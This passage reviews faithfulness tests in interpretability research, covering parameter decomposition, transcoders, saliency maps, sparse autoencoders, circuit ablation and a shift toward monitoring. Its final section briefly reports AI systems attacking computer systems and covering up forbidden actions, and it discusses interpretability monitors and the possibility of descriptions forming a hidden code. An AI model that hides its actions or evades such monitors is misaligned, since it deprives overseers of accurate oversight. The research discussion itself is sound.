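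The shorter explanation is more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but less faithful than the longer one. Nobody has interpreted all 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find sub-networks, because a mask usually has to work only when everything outside it is switched off.

### Removing and rewriting single subcomponents

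Ablation directly supports some of the roles assigned to individual subcomponents. One subcomponent of the first pathway writes gender information into the position after "princess". Removing it from the full model changed the top prediction from "her" to "his". Another subcomponent helps the model attend to recent words. Removing it greatly reduced this attention in several attention heads, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect. Treating each head as a separate part would have split this mechanism.

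The researchers also edited the model by changing a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. A rank-one subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another. They kept the read direction and replaced the write direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The model then became much more likely to complete emoticons with "o".

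This successful prediction about a new intervention is relevant to predictive faithfulness, but it confirms only what the subcomponent responds to. The edit discarded what the subcomponent originally wrote, so its success doesn't show whether the researchers understood that output. They also acknowledge picking this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

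Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than the manual edit when it had enough data. A small addition to the same weight matrix, trained on 947 examples, produced the "o" and disturbed other predictions less. When trained on only ten examples, it disturbed predictions around the emoticons less than the manual edit did but disturbed predictions in the rest of the text more.

### Comparison with transcoders

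The main alternative is the transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with either transcoders or the important subcomponents from VPD, and VPD increased the prediction error less for the same number of active parts. But the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately, while VPD was trained on the model's final output, which is what the test measured.

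When both methods were trained on the final output, the best transcoders raised the error less than VPD did under the conditions they were trained for. One group, trained on the original model's activations, raised the error by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained this way raised it by around 3 when each one received activations containing the errors of earlier ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested. That consistency is better evidence of faithfulness than a low error in one condition, because an accurate copy of what a layer does should work in all of them.

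### Grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be a group of them. In the toy networks, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For the language model, they used a clustering algorithm that minimises the length of a description:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + αr)

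Here s is the number of positions where the group is needed, k is the number of groups, r is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α is a constant the researcher chooses. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits. Merging two subcomponents removes the need to name a second group where both are needed, but adds the description of an unneeded subcomponent where only one is. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two subcomponents are needed equally often. If each is needed at half of the positions where the other is, merging them lowers the cost when α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90 per cent, the limit rises to about 60.

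This again requires a partition, now of subcomponents instead of neurons, and a choice of how coarse to make it. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. Their algorithm also compares importance only at the same position in the text, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose parts act on different words. The evidence for VPD is therefore mostly about single subcomponents, not complete mechanisms.

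### Settings, seeds and cost

The number of subcomponents used doesn't seem to depend much on how many the researcher allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues made between half and four times the usual number available, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by one count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given. Other settings matter more. In the toy networks, SPD used too many subcomponents if the importance penalty was too weak, and split the shared block of output weights if it was too strong. For VPD, this penalty and two learning rates usually need the most tuning.

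The subcomponents change with the random seed. The researchers decomposed the same language model five times and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for the directions they write, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The last figure is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Before training, whole subcomponents had a similarity of only 0.01, so the runs agree to some extent. Transcoders that imitated each layer separately were more consistent, at 0.61 or 0.81 depending on the type, but those trained on the final output scored only 0.35 or 0.44.

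Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that mechanistic faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds. They could be right, but there was only one network, so differences between networks can't explain the disagreement. If many decompositions are equally good, a subcomponent that appears in one of them is a useful way to describe the network, not a part that exists independently of the description.

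Decomposing the model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each step required running the model several times. The published dimensions of the network that predicts the importance values imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Its input is the whole text, including words after the current position. A reader can inspect the subcomponents, but has to rely on this uninterpreted network to know which ones matter.

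### An independent test on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. To measure how coherent a component was, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated the component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They also removed the components that seemed to affect a chosen feature, and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. A score of 1 in the last two columns means no better than removing random components.

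| Model | Odd one out, VPD (%) | Odd one out, ASPD (%) | Edit, VPD | Edit, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37 | 68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22 | 57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were barely more coherent than chance, if at all. Ignoring weak activations, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, did not change this. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to VPD learning from the model's final output, which in a deep model is many layers away from the weight matrix being split. ASPD instead learns to reproduce the matrix's own output, and links each component to a feature of the model's activations.

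The comparison is not entirely even, because Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model. ASPD also drops the terms that make the components sum to the original weights and withstand removal, since Cao and colleagues found that these terms had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Those measures don't test mechanistic faithfulness, so ASPD's components could be easier to name and still fail under adversarial removal. These differences don't explain the editing results as easily. If VPD's components were the parts that these matrices use, removing the ones linked to a feature should have affected that feature more selectively than removing components at random.

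## Faithfulness tests for saliency maps, circuits and sparse features

Cao and colleagues compared components with random ones, a check that researchers had already applied to other kinds of explanation. Work on saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits has produced several such checks, and some expose weaknesses in the evidence for groups of neurons.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

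A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that supposedly mattered most to a network's prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change with a small change in each pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several kinds of map by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether the maps changed. They did this in two ways:

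- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original.
- They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Gradient maps changed a lot in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a neural network. A crisp outline of a bird in a guided backpropagation map therefore doesn't show that the map explains how the network recognises birds, because the method produces the outline even when the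 network can't recognise them.

Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird was still visible in their maps after several layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, almost immediately lost all relation to the original signs. The bird's outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their importance is zero whatever the weights are.

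Passing the test doesn't show that a method is faithful, since one that returned fresh random noise every time would also produce different maps. Failing it may not show that a method is unfaithful either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed a modified version of the test. When an image has one object on a plain background, even a good map of a trained network may resemble a map of a random one, because there is only one thing to highlight. Researchers still use the original test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the layers of an image classifier changed its maps substantially.

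### Scrambling the network before looking for modules

The comparison with shuffled weights applies the first test to a clustering score, but not to the descriptions people give the clusters. Suppose volunteers look at the images that most strongly activate each cluster and name a theme for most of the clusters. They should also be shown images for clusters from an untrained network, without being told which network each cluster came from. If they find themes just as often for the untrained network, the themes are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

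Filan and colleagues in effect ran the second test on the n-cut when they trained networks to memorise random labels for images of noise. Those networks were about as clusterable as digit classifiers, so the n-cut fails the test as a sign of meaningful sub-tasks.

Adebayo and colleagues also point out, more generally, that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that don't alter the explanation it produces. If the explanation needs to reflect one of those changes, the method is unsuitable, and no experiment is needed to show this.

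A graph built from the absolute values of a network's weights stays the same when a weight changes sign, so no partition of it can explain why one network outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. Rescaling ReLU neurons can also change the graph's communities without changing what the network computes. Using signed weights, as Watanabe and colleagues did in 2018, fixes the first problem but not the second.

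### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, rely on superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and there can be more features than neurons. If x is a layer's list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the strengths from x, and its decoder stores the directions and uses the strengths to compute their weighted sum. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most strengths at zero. Some designs instead limit the number of active features directly.

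For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activations (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. That feature involves both neurons, and each neuron can also contribute to many other features, whereas in a partition each neuron belongs to only one group.

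*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap, Lawson and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random transformer's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond to legal terms simply because they occur together in the text. An understandable feature may therefore reflect the text rather than the model.

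### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders learn the true directions by training them on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a known direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

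In the simplest version, every planted feature was equally common. Three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features; BatchTopK, for example, recovered three. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9 per cent.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

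This second result is less damning than the percentages make it look. The distribution Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. An autoencoder that finds only these common features therefore captures most of the activity, but it misses the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for. This explanation does not apply to the version with equally common features, where the variance explained was almost useless as a sign that the autoencoder had found the right features.

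Researchers who test community detection on planted groups should likewise include groups of very different sizes and activity levels. They should report results for the small or less active groups separately, because an average score will mostly reflect the large or more active ones.

### Partly random autoencoders

Real language models have no known features, so researchers judge an autoencoder by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would do on those measures if part of it had never learned anything. They made three versions:

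- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each feature responds to, while the thresholds and the directions in the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

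They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens of text, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where each autoencoder had 73,728 features, and from two other layers, one of them in Llama-3-8B. The measures they used were:

- Reconstruction is the share of variance explained.
- Interpretability is how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to tell 50 passages that activate it from 50 random ones that don't.
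- Probing is how accurately the single best feature identifies a property of the text, such as its sentiment.
- Causal editing is how cleanly a swap of features changes one fact and spares the rest. After a swap from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French.

The published summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best partly random version on each measure, and the best version differs by measure. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table gives separate scores for each version for one design, BatchTopK, in Gemma-2-2B.

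| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single random version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on 30 comparisons for each measure, across different models and designs. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

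The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing. Each score is the average of two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, and such an edit fails the first completely and passes the second completely. The frozen decoder scored 0.05 above this baseline and the trained autoencoder 0.22 above it, which is a large difference. At a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained one. No version edited facts successfully there, so we can learn little about random features from those results.

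The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing, but it is not very random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 takes a lot of learning. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.681.

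The interpretability results are harder to dismiss, but the test's design suggests why the scores are so high. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis but is described as "sport", and the test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones. If one random passage is about football and the rest are not about sport, the description is right for 99 of the 100 passages, although it is far too broad. Replacing the random passages with near misses, such as passages about other sports, would make the test much stricter. Probing has a similar weakness because it picks the best of tens of thousands of features, and some of them will match a property by luck.

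Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, and the evidence supports little more than that. The results show that an autoencoder can score well on these measures even if its features are partly arbitrary, but don't establish that the trained features are arbitrary.

A random baseline for groups of neurons should get every advantage the real groups get. If a researcher matches each cluster with the class it affects most, writes the best description of it, or trains a readout on it, they should do the same for the random groups. Rossigneux and Haroun tested arbitrary blocks of neurons and found that, in one layer, matching each block with its own classes was alone enough to make it look about as specialised as a module trained through competition.

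### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists had earlier found a similar problem in their own methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) retells a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the people's emotions. The scanner had measured so many points that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

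Researchers studying modules can easily make the same mistake. With 12 clusters and ten classes, there are 120 cluster-class pairs to test. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 per cent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 120. A cluster would then have to outrank at least 2,399 random groups, instead of 19, for its link to a class to count as significant.

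Méloux and colleagues also cite a case in which different teams of neuroscientists analysed the same data to answer the same question and reached different results. They also note that neuroscientists learned to distrust reverse inference, such as concluding that a person is afraid because a brain region associated with fear is active. The conclusion doesn't follow if the region is also active for other reasons. Similarly, a group of neurons that matters for arithmetic may be active when the model is not doing arithmetic.

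Their remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a survey. Researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. For a partition, they could report how often each pair of neurons falls in the same group across different data samples and starting points, instead of giving a single partition.

### One circuit with two scores

To test a circuit, researchers keep its components, ablate everything else and see how much of the model's performance remains. A common way to express the result, similar to the score that Hanna and colleagues used, is

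faithfulness = (circuit − floor) ÷ (full model − floor)

The floor is the model's performance with every component ablated.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the ablated parts, even in a simple case. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is the sum of the contributions of two components. Component A contributes 3 on one input but averages 0 over all inputs. Component B always contributes 4, so the full model's preference on that input is 7. A researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit.

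| Replacement | Circuit | Floor | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |

Both numbers are correct. The mean ablation shows that A accounts for everything that makes this input different from the average one, while the zero ablation shows that A accounts for less than half of the preference itself, most of which comes from a constant. The networks in InterpBench behaved similarly, supporting their intended circuits under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. So a circuit's score means little without the type of ablation and the question the researcher wanted to answer.

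A score near 1 can also result from averaging. If a circuit scores 1.5 on half the inputs and 0.5 on the other half, its average is 1, but it never reproduces what the model does. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can outperform the whole model, as the six subcomponents behind "The princess lost her crown" did.

Tests that keep one cluster and switch off the rest, like those of Golechha and colleagues, give this kind of score. Repeating them with two or three replacement values for the switched-off neurons would show whether a cluster is sufficient on its own or works only when the other neurons are in a particular state.

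### Two circuits in the same network

Several circuits can also pass the same test in one network. The following network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is above 0.5. This sum is 2 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

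If we set h₃ and h₄ to zero, the network is still always right. The first two units detect that one input is on without the other. The network is also always right if we set h₁ and h₂ to zero instead. The last two units count the inputs that are on and cancel the total if there are two. These two methods use different units, and each seems to be a complete explanation. Six of the 15 possible sets of hidden units give the right answer for every input.

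Even a single unit can have two descriptions. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, "a is on and b is off" and "a is greater than b" both correctly describe when h₁ is active. The descriptions differ only for other input values. With a = 3 and b = 2, both inputs are on, but h₁ has an activation of 1, so the second description is better.

In statistical terms, the circuit is not identifiable from this test, meaning that the results don't single out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues think this helps explain why interpretability research is so prone to false discoveries and results that don't generalise. A stricter test, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues apply, requires the network's answers to stay right whichever parts outside the circuit are removed. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ fails, because removing h₄ but not h₃ makes the network wrongly answer "yes" when both inputs are 1. The circuit of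 h₃ and h₄ passes, since the answers are right whether h₁, h₂, both or neither remain. But h₁, h₂ and h₄ together also pass, so even the stricter test doesn't single out one circuit.

Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, and that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features. They cite one study that compared circuits across training stages and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, though not necessarily the specific neurons. If the same holds for modules, researchers should compare what modules do in different networks before comparing which neurons belong to them.

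### Several explanations at once

A researcher with two explanations may be able to keep both. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and the greenhouse network from earlier had two correct groupings that were useful for different repairs. In the example above, "h₁ and h₂ are enough to do the task" and "h₃ and h₄ are enough to do the task" are both true. They conflict only if each is taken as the sole explanation of how the network does the task.

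Two explanations can be compared by looking for an intervention whose result they predict differently. If there is none, they describe the same thing, and one can choose whichever is more convenient. If there is one, it can be run to test them. It is reasonable to accept multiple explanations that survive this comparison, but not a partition that is consistent with every rival only because it makes no predictions.

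### From complete explanations to monitoring

Some of the largest research groups have stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

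Much of Lindsey's reasoning is about urgency. Newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while tools that translate activations into text have progressed faster and now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

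This is evidence of what an experienced team expects to be useful soon. It isn't an experimental result, and it doesn't show that networks lack separable parts or that nobody will find them. The old programme also wasn't mainly about dividing neurons into communities, so its difficulties aren't direct evidence against that method.

Newer tools also face the problem of faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. As with sparse autoencoders, the training rewards good reconstruction. It doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so in principle the two models could settle on a code in which the words don't have their usual meanings. The researchers therefore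 checked their case studies with other methods. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, which is evidence that the descriptions are useful, whether or not each one is accurate.

Some recent work on components challenges the reason for grouping neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers have assumed. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model in which only some of the MLP neurons process each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, chosen separately for each input, raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one much more important than the others.

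A language model given written descriptions of the neurons could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this was the easy version of the test, with random text as the comparison. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The descriptions also let a model write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. These last two results are stronger, and both test predictions about situations that the original activations did not include. Few studies of communities have attempted anything similar.

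Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text and steer models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, from a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They selected neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. If single neurons are this useful, researchers who group them will have to show that a group predicts something its individual neurons don't.
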